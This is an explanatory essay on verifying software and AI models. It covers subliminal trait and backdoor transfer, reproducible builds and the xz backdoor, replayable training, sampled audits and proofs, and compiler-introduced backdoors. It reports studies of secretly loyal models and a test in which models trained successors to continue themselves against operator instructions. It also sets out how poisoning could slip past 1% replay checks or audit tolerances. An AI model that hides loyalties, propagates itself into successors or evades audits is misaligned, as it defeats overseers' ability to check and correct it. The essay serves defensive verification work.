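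The result closest to Thompson's attack involved a backdoor. The teacher answered in French about 95% of the time when a question contained a woman's name, and answered other questions in English. The students saw only numbers from this teacher, yet they answered 23.5% of questions with a woman's name in French, and none of the others. So they had picked up the trigger as well as the behaviour, though much more weakly than the teacher.

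Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof. In most of these experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which carry more information than the words themselves. When students learned the backdoor from the numbers alone, the researchers needed 50 times as much data and got a weaker effect. Companies use such probabilities in distillation, but some other settings that strengthened the effect are unusual.

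Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA, in a small model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to add a single fixed vector to its activations, which makes its answers more likely to show the trait. As evidence, it reports that traits such a vector could not produce directly, such as a love of raccoons, also failed to transfer. This explanation may be right for simple preferences, but Dubiński and colleagues found that adding such a vector reproduced the letter counting less well than subliminal learning did.

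### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. The result of a later letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues was consistent with this. A student from a different model family than its teacher scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had no special training in counting.

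Other results from 2026 suggest this limit is less strict. Tang and colleagues worked with small models whose history they knew, and varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Some transfer still occurred after every change. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the trained students showed a stronger preference than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, typically by less than one percentage point.

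*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows a similar gap in larger models. After training on number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. The preference can therefore transfer without a shared base, but transfer through number lists is far stronger with one.

Ordinary text passes traits between model families more easily than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used short answers to everyday questions to pass on a favourable view of a politician, a religion or a country. The transfer worked between models from different companies and survived all 11 defences the researchers applied to the data, including having another model reword every answer. This may partly be a different effect, since text can carry shades of meaning that numbers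 can't, but someone who has to approve the data faces the problem either way.

The experiments with ordinary text suggest that developers shouldn't count on preventing the transfer by taking training data only from an unrelated model, though this would remove most of the effect with number lists. The defence resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler from an independent source, but developers have no equivalent of his final comparison, because nobody knows what the weights of a clean student should be. They could also look for the transfer itself, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method for finding and preventing it without knowing the trait in advance.

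### Secret loyalties and successor models

Much of the concern about hidden traits is about who might benefit from them. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a *secret loyalty* as a model's tendency to advance a particular actor's interests without the model's operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the model's developer. A model with a broad secret loyalty would decide for itself when and how to help the actor, unlike one with a simple backdoor, which ties one trigger to one action.

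Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* extends this to later generations of models. In its scenario, AI systems do nearly all AI research, and a secretly loyal model tampers with that work so that future models share its loyalty. The people in charge might then keep replacing their models without removing the loyalty, just as Unix programmers could recompile Thompson's clean source without removing his backdoor.

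Parts of this scenario have experimental support. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models to have a narrow loyalty to a politician. Audits by conversation mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data picked out poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that data checks could do much worse if the loyalty came from innocent-looking text. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a trigger and its hidden behaviour can pass, at least in part, from one model to the next.

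In the test scenarios of *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), models with influence over a successor often trained it to share their own idea of what they are. Some made it a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instruction. This evidence concerns a model's identity, not loyalty to an outsider, and a test scenario is very different from control over a real training run.

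The conjecture is that these parts can be combined, so that someone can give a model a broad loyalty, the model can hide it while doing research for a company that is looking for hidden loyalties, and the loyalty survives the rest of the successor's training. Passive inheritance would probably not be enough over many generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through repeated rounds in which each student becomes the next teacher. When the trait reached the first student, it persisted but slowly faded. To prevent this fading, a secretly loyal model would have to plant its loyalty again in each successor, as Thompson's compiler did with its backdoor.

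## Reproducible builds and the xz backdoor

The SolarWinds intruders broke into the build process and got malicious code into a program without using Thompson's trick. *Reproducible builds* can expose such tampering, but only if honest builds of the same source match bit for bit.

Members of Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015. Much of its work is finding out why builds of the same source code differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

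### Why two builds of the same source differ

Suppose a C program contains this line:

```
printf("Built at " __TIME__ "\n");
```

The compiler replaces `__TIME__` with the time of day, so two builds a second apart give different binaries. Timestamps are by far the most common cause of differences, according to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk by a Debian developer who has worked on the problem since 2014. The usual remedy is to set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed date, often that of the last change to the source, which build tools then use instead of the current time. If dates still get into the files, Fedora's `add-determinism` tool cleans them up after the build.

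The next cause Levsen lists is build paths. Compilers record the directory that held the source, such as `/home/anna/project`, so that debugging tools can find it later. Builders can all use the same directory, or tell the compiler to write a fixed name instead.

File order matters because a script that lists a directory's files gets them in whatever order the file system returns, and the linker may then join them in that order. Sorting the list solves this. Developers find packages with the problem by using disorderfs, a file system designed to behave inconsistently, which Reproducible Builds (2026) describes in its July report.

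Builds also run many jobs in parallel, and the output can depend on which job finishes first. Developers can fix this by collecting the results in a fixed order or running the affected step one job at a time. openSUSE's *Reproducible Builds Status* lists parallelism as a cause of varying output in the audio program flacon. It also lists a package whose output depends on the build machine's processor and another that contains a random identifier. Developers can fix the first by specifying one processor type for all builds, and the second by computing the identifier from the file's contents.

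Nearly all such differences are harmless, but they matter for security because an attacker's change is hard to notice in a package that never matches.

### Who rebuilds and compares

Rebuilders compare *hashes*, which are short fingerprints of files. A file's hash changes if any bit of the file changes, so two people can check whether their large binaries match by comparing one line of text, without sending each other the files.

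When Debian's build machines compile a package, they write a file that lists the exact versions of the compiler and everything else they used. A program called rebuilderd installs the listed versions on a clean system, compiles the source again and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. Reproducible Builds stressed this comparison in its May 2026 report. Developers used to build each package twice on test machines, which shows that the package can be reproduced, but only a comparison with the distributed file can reveal a compromised build machine.

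In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages in Debian's next release, codenamed forky, were reproducible on ordinary PC processors, compared with 95.6% in the current release. That same weekend, Debian began to keep new packages out of forky if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and to hold back existing packages that stop being reproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). The release team grants exceptions, and packages that already failed may stay for now. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) found a reproducibility rate above 90% across more than 80,000 packages in NixOS, the distribution in the `strip` experiment.

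Outside Linux distributions, the figures can be much lower. Reproducible Builds summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, where most Python programmers get their packages. Only 15.4% of the rebuilds by one tool, and 19.1% of those by another, were identical to the published files. The researchers wrote a program that disregards explainable differences. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% of the first tool's and 78.9% of the second's. This is useful, but the rules about what to disregard become part of the trusted base.

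A build that once matched can also stop matching later. One user found that Arch Linux's rebuilder listed the text-search tool grep as reproducible while his own rebuilds failed. The build downloads translations from the internet, and these change over time. In a study of F-Droid, a store of open-source Android apps, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched.

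Few people do this work. Levsen counted five or six installations of rebuilderd for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked his audience to set up more, so that nobody has to trust him alone. Debian users can run a command that shows how many of their installed packages a rebuilder has reproduced (all but 60 of 2,268 on the system Levsen showed), but they have to trust the rebuilder's report. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which many NixOS users sign and submit the hashes of their own builds. The system had collected more than 150,000 reports, although a single server still gathers them.

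Rebuilding also doesn't protect someone who receives a different file from everyone else. Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* points out that a malicious supplier could send a bad binary to one chosen person. It describes a remedy called binary transparency, in which the supplier publishes the hash of every release in a public log and users check that the log includes the hash of their copy.

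### Growing a compiler from a few hundred bytes

A rebuilder that copies Debian's build environment also copies its compiler, so comparing hashes would not reveal a backdoor like Thompson's. Diverse double-compiling is one way to address this. Another is *bootstrappable builds*, which start from a binary small enough for a person to read instead of a ready-made compiler.

Since 2023 the Linux distribution Guix has grown its software from a seed of 357 bytes, about 24 times the length of `adder2`. The seed is a program called hex0, which reads digits in base 16, skips any comments and writes the corresponding bytes. Given the text `83 c0 02`, it would write the `add` instruction from `adder2`. Someone with a processor manual and some patience can check every instruction in it. The rest follows in stages:

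1. Hex0 translates a slightly better translator, which programmers have written as base-16 digits with comments. The new one understands labels, so programmers no longer have to work out by hand how far each jump goes.
2. After a few more rounds of this there is a simple assembler, and then a compiler for a small part of C.
3. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler, and Mes builds a modified version of tcc.
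4. Tcc builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones, and these compile everything else.

This removes most of the ready-made binaries that the `strip` attack relied on, but the chain still runs on an existing processor and operating system, and Guix uses a ready-made interpreter of about 25 megabytes to direct the builds. People also have to read the source of each stage, and while hex0 takes about an afternoon to read, GCC has millions of lines.

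### How the xz backdoor worked

In 2024 an attacker got a backdoor into several Linux distributions without breaking into a build machine or altering a compiler.

Xz is a compression program, and its library, liblzma, is on nearly every Linux system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on both. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year, other accounts with no history in the project complained about its slow progress and pressed Collin to take on another maintainer. Jia Tan got the role and was publishing releases by 2023. The name was probably false, and the complaints were probably part of the plan to insert the backdoor.

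Two versions of the source matter here. Developers keep the source and the history of every change in a public *repository*. For each release they also package the source into an archive, and distributions such as Debian often build from the archive. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, with parts of the backdoor in each place:

1. Two new test files went into the repository. A compression library needs test files full of random or damaged data, so nobody expects to be able to read them. One contained a hidden script and the other contained compiled machine code.
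2. The release archive contained an altered copy of `build-to-host.m4`, a standard helper file for configuring builds. This file was not in the repository. When someone built xz from the archive, the altered lines extracted the hidden script and ran it.
3. The script continued only if the machine was a 64-bit PC running Linux, the compiler was gcc, and the build looked like that of a Debian package or of an RPM package, the kind Fedora uses.
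4. It then extracted the machine code and had the linker join it to liblzma.

Debian and Fedora had modified `sshd`, the program that accepts remote logins, which caused it to load liblzma too. Once loaded, the backdoor took over a function that `sshd` uses to check keys. Anyone with a certain secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian and noticed that `sshd` used a surprising amount of processor time, even for failed logins. A login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He also remembered odd warnings from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier, and traced both problems to liblzma. Freund wrote that he first suspected that Debian's package had been compromised, then found that the problem came from xz itself.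 He announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before it had reached the stable releases of the major distributions.

### What the checks would have shown

Reproducible builds would not have caught the xz backdoor, though they can catch the kind of attack Freund first suspected. Debian's source package contained the release archive, so a rebuilder would have compiled that archive in the same environment and obtained the same liblzma, including the backdoor. The hashes would have matched because Debian's build machine had compiled the source correctly. Using a compiler bootstrapped from hex0 would not have helped either, since the original compiler had not been tampered with. The digital signature on the archive was valid because Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer.

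Comparing the release archive with the repository could have caught the attack, because only the archive contained the altered `build-to-host.m4`. But release archives normally contain extra files that tools generate, and many legitimate projects ship a file with this name. A reviewer would have had to notice the file and compare it with the original from the GNU project.

The reviewer also has to know which state of the repository an archive came from. Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that identifies it from the files' contents. In a test on 2,984 Python packages, the labels that developers attach to releases were enough to identify it for 85%. For the rest, reviewers relying on labels would have had to look through more than 10 million changes, which VCAligner cut to under 65,000. The tool also separates files that someone has altered from files that exist only in the archive,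 such as the one used in the xz backdoor.

A paper by Malka that Malka and Engelen cite argues that reproducible builds could have detected the attack. Someone would have to build xz twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and compare the two binaries. Extra files that don't affect the binaries would not show up as differences. Both builds would have to run inside Debian's or Fedora's normal packaging process, because anywhere else the hidden script would have stopped at its third step and the two binaries would have been clean and identical.

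All these comparisons work only because Jia Tan put the altered helper file in the archive but not in the repository. Jia Tan had write access to the repository and could have added the file there too. The archive and the repository would then have matched, although another developer might have seen the file in the public history and asked about it.

The test files were in the repository the whole time. Jia Tan replaced them in March and wrote in the accompanying note that a fixed random seed would make them easier to reproduce in future. Nobody could check this, because the change didn't include a program that generated them. A project can prevent this by refusing any binary test file that others can't regenerate.

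### Origin and good behaviour

A matching rebuild proves where a binary came from, but as Levsen says, insecure software remains insecure even when it is built reproducibly. The same limit will apply to a neural network whose training others can repeat. Somebody still has to inspect the same source that was compiled. With xz, anyone who reviewed the repository was reading different source from what Debian built.

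Reading the right source code may not be enough. Educated Guesswork notes that reviewers look at essentially every line that goes into Chrome and Firefox, and both browsers still ship with security holes, even though author and reviewer both want the code to be secure. A malicious author needs only one exploitable mistake, which doesn't have to look like a backdoor, so the reviewer would have to find every mistake.

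Jia Tan made a change of this kind too. Xz can use a Linux feature that restricts which files a program may touch, and one of its build systems compiles a few lines of test code to check whether the feature is available. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a full stop to those lines. The test code could no longer compile, so that build system always left the protection out. Anyone could have read the full stop in the public repository, and a faithful rebuild would have reproduced its effect.

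## Open-1B: a language model whose training can be replayed

An outsider can check a Debian package by compiling the source again and comparing hashes. The same check would work for a neural network if the developer published the data, the training code and the weights, and a second training run gave the same weights. Some developers publish all three, but a second run normally gives slightly different weights. A mismatch then doesn't show whether the developer used undeclared data or a computer rounded a number differently.

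In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model whose training others can repeat bit for bit, one step at a time.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store most fractions in *floating point*, a format with a limited number of digits, and round the result of nearly every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

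```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100     100.4 rounds to 100, both times
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101     100.8 rounds to 101
```

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6.

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip. An ordinary processor may add the same numbers from first to last. The weights computed on the two processors then differ in their last digits after the first step, and every later step builds on that difference.

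Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same setup. An auditor usually has different hardware, and far less of it.

### How Gensyn removed the differences

The main tool is RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *Open-1B* (2026), it gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It does this by fixing several things that chips normally handle in their own way:

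- **Order of sums.** RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order everywhere, even where the hardware would be faster with another.
- **Rounding.** Many chips can compute a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, or in two that round twice. With three digits, 1.23 × 1.01 + 0.003 gives 1.25 the first way and 1.24 the second. RepOps always uses two.
- **Tiny numbers.** Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, and other chips keep them by default. RepOps makes every chip follow Apple's.
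- **Random numbers.** The same seed gives different random numbers on different chips. RepOps calculates the i-th random number directly from the seed and i, so it makes no difference which chip does the work.

The order of the training text also has to stay the same, but in ordinary training it changes with the number of GPUs. Open-1B's training code arranges the text in a single sequence of windows of about 4,100 tokens (words or parts of words). With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8, but in both cases it contains the same text and comes at the same point in training.

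Finally, the GPUs have to add up their results. The standard software for this adds them in an order that suits the network between the machines, so Gensyn replaced it with a version that always uses the same order.

### The audit of one step

Gensyn trained Open-1B on 48 GPUs, in six machines of eight. In a typical step, the cluster processed 1,152 windows and calculated the *gradient*, the list of the slopes ∂L/∂w for all the weights. An auditor with a single GPU, or even a laptop, can repeat the step by taking the part of each GPU in turn:

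1. Load the state of the training run before the step. This includes the weights and the running averages that the training code uses to set the size of each change. Gensyn published the full state every 100 steps, so to reach a step in between, the auditor first has to replay the steps since the last published state.
2. Reconstruct the step's 1,152 windows from the seed and the public data.
3. Process the 24 windows of the first GPU, four at a time, and average their gradients.
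4. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in the first machine, adding each result to a running total in order, and take the average.
5. Repeat this for the other five machines. Then add the six results in the order the cluster used, which was ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
6. Average the total, update the weights, hash the new state and compare the hash with the one Gensyn published for this step.

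Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so if all the hashes match, the final weights follow from the initial random weights. Anyone can calculate those initial weights from the published seed, 42.

Technical problems interrupted training several times. After each restart, the cluster repeated some earlier steps, so Gensyn's team could compare the new hashes with the old ones.

At the speed the software reached on one machine, a single GPU of the type Gensyn used would take about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to share the work. If they choose steps at random, they will need about 373,000 audits to cover 99% of the run's 80,957 steps, because many audits will repeat earlier ones. A shared list of audited steps would avoid the repeats, but each auditor would then have to trust the others' reports, much as most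 Debian users trust a rebuilder.

### What it cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on about 400 billion tokens, which took 27.8 days of computing. The same model trained 6.8 times as fast on one machine with PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and 5.2 times as fast on six machines. These figures leave out the hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. A typical step took 28 seconds.

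The finished model is also weaker than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. It averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. OLMo's developers used ten times as much text, which probably explains much of the gap. Gensyn also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers to save time, which made the model slightly worse than a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data.

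Most of the slowdown comes from making very different chips produce the same results. Repeating a run exactly on identical hardware adds much less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the overhead at 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. But auditors would then need the same kind of GPUs, and some of the ways developers split very large models across GPUs are still hard to make deterministic.

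### The same library on every machine

Gensyn published the training code, the data and the audit program, but it describes RepOps as proprietary. The library belongs to the trusted base because the original cluster and every auditor run it. If RepOps contained a few lines that changed the gradient slightly whenever a certain phrase appeared in the text, every machine would make the same change and all the hashes would match. Reproducible builds failed to detect the altered `strip` in NixOS for the same reason.

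The variety of hardware helps protect against bad chips, but not against a bad library. A fault or backdoor in one type of GPU would cause a mismatch on an Apple chip or an ordinary processor, unless someone had planted the same flaw there.

Diverse double-compiling avoids a similar problem by using a second compiler from an independent source. For Open-1B, the obvious candidate for a second library is PyTorch, but its results would not match bit for bit. Even when Donaghy and colleagues compared only how gradients are added up within a machine, the results from a single device and from NVIDIA's standard software agreed only to about one part in 100 billion.

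Wheeler's two compilers also produced different binaries at first, and only the second round of compiling gave identical bits. Training has no such second round, because two networks with slightly different weights are not programs for training Open-1B and so can't produce a pair of files that should match.

An auditor could instead repeat single steps in PyTorch and accept small differences, which would not build up because each audit starts from published weights. This check would expose a crude change to the gradient, but an attacker could try to keep the differences below the auditor's limit.

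An independent team could come closer to Wheeler's check by writing a second library from a complete specification of the arithmetic, including the order of every sum. The two libraries should then give identical bits, and a mismatch would mean at least one was faulty. Donaghy and colleagues describe the main rules, but a complete specification would need much more detail. If Gensyn published the source code of RepOps, outsiders could also read it and use ordinary double-compiling to check the compilers that build it.

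### Fingerprints and occasional replay

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a scheme that needs much less computation. A recording program runs next to the training code on the trainer's own computers. For every step, it records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. It then draws a random number to decide whether to replay the step on the spot and compare the results, which it does with a probability of 1%. Because the draw comes after the recording, the trainer can't know in advance which steps the program will replay. The records form a signed chain, which a verifier can check without a GPU and without seeing the training data.

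Recording all the weights at every step would be slow. The fingerprint is a hash of a much smaller set of weighted sums. Take a network with two weights and the single sum

0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂.

A change to either weight alone changes the sum. To keep the sum the same, an attacker has to change both weights in a fixed proportion, for example by adding 0.8 to w₁ and subtracting 0.6 from w₂. In a real network, with many weights and random coefficients, a change that keeps all the sums the same has to affect many weights. A replay also compares one weight chosen at random, which makes such a change easier to catch.

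Training a model of 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The scheme avoids most of Open-1B's overhead because it replays each step on the machines that originally ran it, so results never have to match across different chips.

The drawback is that the scheme relies on a different trusted base. The trainer controls the computers that run the recording program, so a dishonest trainer could try to make it sign false records. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy the code out or modify it. They call this an engineering assumption. It seems reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which is how they use the scheme, but it is a strong assumption about a company or a state with much to gain from cheating and plenty of time to take the program apart. A cryptographic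 proof could replace the disguised program, but it would be slower.

### How many altered steps escape

If a checker replays each step with probability p, the probability of missing all of k altered steps is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, this gives:

| Altered steps | Chance that all of them escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Replaying 1% of the steps therefore protects well against a trainer who has to cheat hundreds of times, but hardly at all against one who has to cheat only once.

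Someone may need to add only a few hundred documents to a model's training data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. A hundred were not enough. The number needed hardly depended on the size of the model or the amount of clean text, and for the largest model the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the same holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

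If a dishonest trainer put each of the 250 documents into a different step, a check of 1% of the steps would miss them all 8% of the time. But the documents together contain about 420,000 tokens, and a typical step of Open-1B processes 4.7 million, so they would all fit into one step. The same check would miss that step 99% of the time.

The attack might not work if one step contained all the documents, however. When Souly and colleagues made 10 to 50% of a batch poisoned examples, the models needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes several steps. A trainer who put 25 documents into each of ten steps of Open-1B would replace less than 1% of the text in each and would escape detection 90% of the time. It isn't known whether ten steps would be enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

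Liu and Sharma report that their scheme detects almost every poisoning attack large enough to matter. But in their tests they spread the changes evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for a random check. Instead of poisoning documents, a trainer could secretly train a model with a backdoor and switch to its weights in a single step. A 1% check would usually miss the switch, although a sudden jump between published checkpoints might reveal it. An audit of every step, as Gensyn proposes, would catch it.

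### Proofs instead of replay

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a short certificate that someone carried out a computation correctly. It keeps chosen inputs, such as the weights, secret, and anyone can check it within seconds. Unlike Training Witnesses, it doesn't require a program that the trainer can't tamper with.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The trainer first publishes a kind of fingerprint of the weights and data, so neither can be changed later without detection. Software then rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. To check a long sum, the trainer and the verifier work in rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the trainer must give a consistent answer, and the number of terms halves. A sum with a million terms takes about 20 rounds, and a false total almost certainly leads to an inconsistency.

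The verifier does little work, but the trainer must account for every intermediate value, so producing a proof is extremely slow. The fastest results for language models are for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a few added weights. According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a fine-tuning step as to carry it out. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times. For training a whole network, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system its developers tested on a small image-recognition network.

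| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one full training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | one LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | one LoRA step | not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | a finished model's score on a chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |

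At Kaizen's speed, proving 80,957 steps would take almost 2.3 years, for a network with less than a hundredth of Open-1B's weights.

zkLLMPoT is fast because it doesn't prove anything about training. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the proof shows how well the model predicts it. Since the auditor chooses the text last, the trainer can't prepare the model for it. This is a test with a trustworthy result, and a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the text would escape it.

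Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out another weakness of existing proofs. The proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, whereas GPUs train with floating-point numbers, so they verify a slightly different computation from the one used in training. The researchers also cite an estimate that proving a full training run with these methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

In their own design, the trainer would publish hashes during training, record the traffic between machines and prove only the steps that an auditor picks. They expect this to add less than 10% to the cost of training and think a proof of concept is about three years away. Nobody has built it yet, and because it also checks only a sample of steps, it too could miss a single altered step. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, takes a more cautious approach in *A system overview for near term low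 trust AI compute verification*. It would rerun a random sample of recorded computations and keep zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they have matured. Given how slow proofs currently are, starting with reruns seems right for anyone who has to check a large training run soon.

### What a perfect match proves

If auditors replay every step of Open-1B's training and all the hashes match, they know that the weights came only from the published data and code, provided RepOps is sound. This rules out a backdoor planted through undeclared data, which no one can rule out for an ordinary open model.

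Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that an auditor can be absolutely certain which biases may be present, because the auditor knows which documents the model learned from but not what it learned from them. The data contain 332 million documents, most of them web pages, and somebody could have put 250 poisoned pages online before anyone collected them. A replay would then reproduce the resulting backdoor exactly, just as a rebuild of xz reproduced Jia Tan's.

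Auditors can at least search the data, and if someone finds bad behaviour later, the published checkpoints help narrow down when it appeared. But auditors have to know what to look for, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest that even then, reading model-written training data may not be enough.

The audit also covers only the first stage of training, text prediction. A chatbot's developer would have to make the later stages repeatable too.

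### From the weights to the answer

What a user sees also depends on the software that runs the audited weights. Companies often use a deep-learning compiler to turn a model into fast code for a particular chip. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor that is absent from the data and the weights, so no check of the training would find it.

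In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result with unmodified compilers. They prepared models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. The attack succeeded on six models with three commercial compilers, and the detectors they tried missed it. They also examined 100 of the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that compilation had created triggers in 31 of them without any attacker.

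Such compilers normally aim to match the original model's results closely rather than bit for bit, and the differences this allows are evidently enough to permit a backdoor. An auditor who has matched every hash of the training run would still have to test the compiled model or insist on serving software that reproduces the original results exactly.

Users of a remote service also can't see which model answers them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check. The service publishes a commitment to the activations it computed for an answer, and the user's computer then requests proof of some of the values in selected layers. With LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the service's computing time, and the user needed no GPU. Baser and colleagues note that the commitments alone don't establish where the committed values came from. Protection against a wrong answer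 is statistical and depends on which layers the user's computer happens to check.

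## CompCert: a compiler with a proof of correctness

A rebuild or a replay can show which source an artefact came from, but not whether the compiler translated that source correctly. A compiler with a bug mistranslates the source the same way every time, so all the hashes match. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that makers of safety-critical software sometimes switch off the compiler's optimisations and inspect the assembly by hand, which is expensive and still doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct.

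Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, and his colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve meaning. The first public version came out in 2008. CompCert now handles almost all of C and produces code for four families of processors.

### The theorem

In words, the theorem is this: if the compiler turns a source program S into code C without reporting an error, and S never does anything undefined, then whatever C does is something S allows. In symbols, with S ⇓ B for "S can run with observable behaviour B":

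Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe ⟹ for every B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B

A behaviour B consists of everything the program reads and writes, and whether and how it stops. B does not include running time or memory use, as CompCert's *Context and motivations* explains. Running time matters for encryption software, which should take equally long whatever the key is, because an attacker can otherwise work out the key from the timing. A compiler could make the running time depend on the key without violating the theorem.

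The implication runs only from C to S because a compiler may choose among the behaviors the source allows. The C language doesn't specify which function call in `f() + g()` runs first, so if both print something, the source allows two outputs and the binary produces one of them.

"Safe" means that no run of S performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. If any run does, the theorem does not apply. Leroy's definition of C is stricter than the standard and specifies the result when a sum is too large, so the theorem covers even the two largest inputs of `adder2`.

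The theorem excludes only silent errors, so the compiler may also reject a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, though it would be useless.

The theorem's main use is to extend results proved about the source program to the binary. If someone has proved that every behaviour of S meets a specification, every behaviour of C meets it too. Without the theorem, a compiler bug could make the binary violate the specification even if the source meets it.

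### A simulation proof in two instructions

For such a proof, Leroy first needed a *formal semantics* for C and assembly, a mathematical definition of what each construct does. For example, the rule for an addition is to add the values of the arguments, store the sum and go on to the next instruction.

CompCert translates in many small passes (14 in the 2009 version), and the proof treats each separately. One pass is register allocation. Before it, a program can use as many temporary variables as it likes. After it, they have to fit into the processor's few registers, with memory for the overflow. Here the pass has put three temporaries into the register `eax`:

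```
before              after
t1 = a + 2          eax = eax + 2
t2 = t1 * 3         eax = eax * 3
```

The proof needs a relation between the states of the two programs that every step preserves. An obvious candidate is that each temporary equals its register. If `a` starts at 5, this fails after the first instruction, when `a` is still 5 but `eax` holds 7. But the program never reads `a` again, so Leroy's relation covers only the temporaries that the program still needs:

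| Point in the program | Before allocation | After allocation | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a = 5 | eax = 5 | a |
| After the first instruction | a = 5, t1 = 7 | eax = 7 | t1 |
| After the second instruction | a = 5, t1 = 7, t2 = 21 | eax = 21 | t2 |

The number 5 plays no part in the proof. Suppose only that `a` and `eax` are equal at the start. Both programs add 2, so `t1` and `eax` are equal after the first instruction. Both then multiply by 3, so `t2` and `eax` are equal after the second. In general, with s ~ s′ for two related states, the proof has to establish:

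if s ~ s′ and s steps to u, then s′ steps to some u′ with u ~ u′

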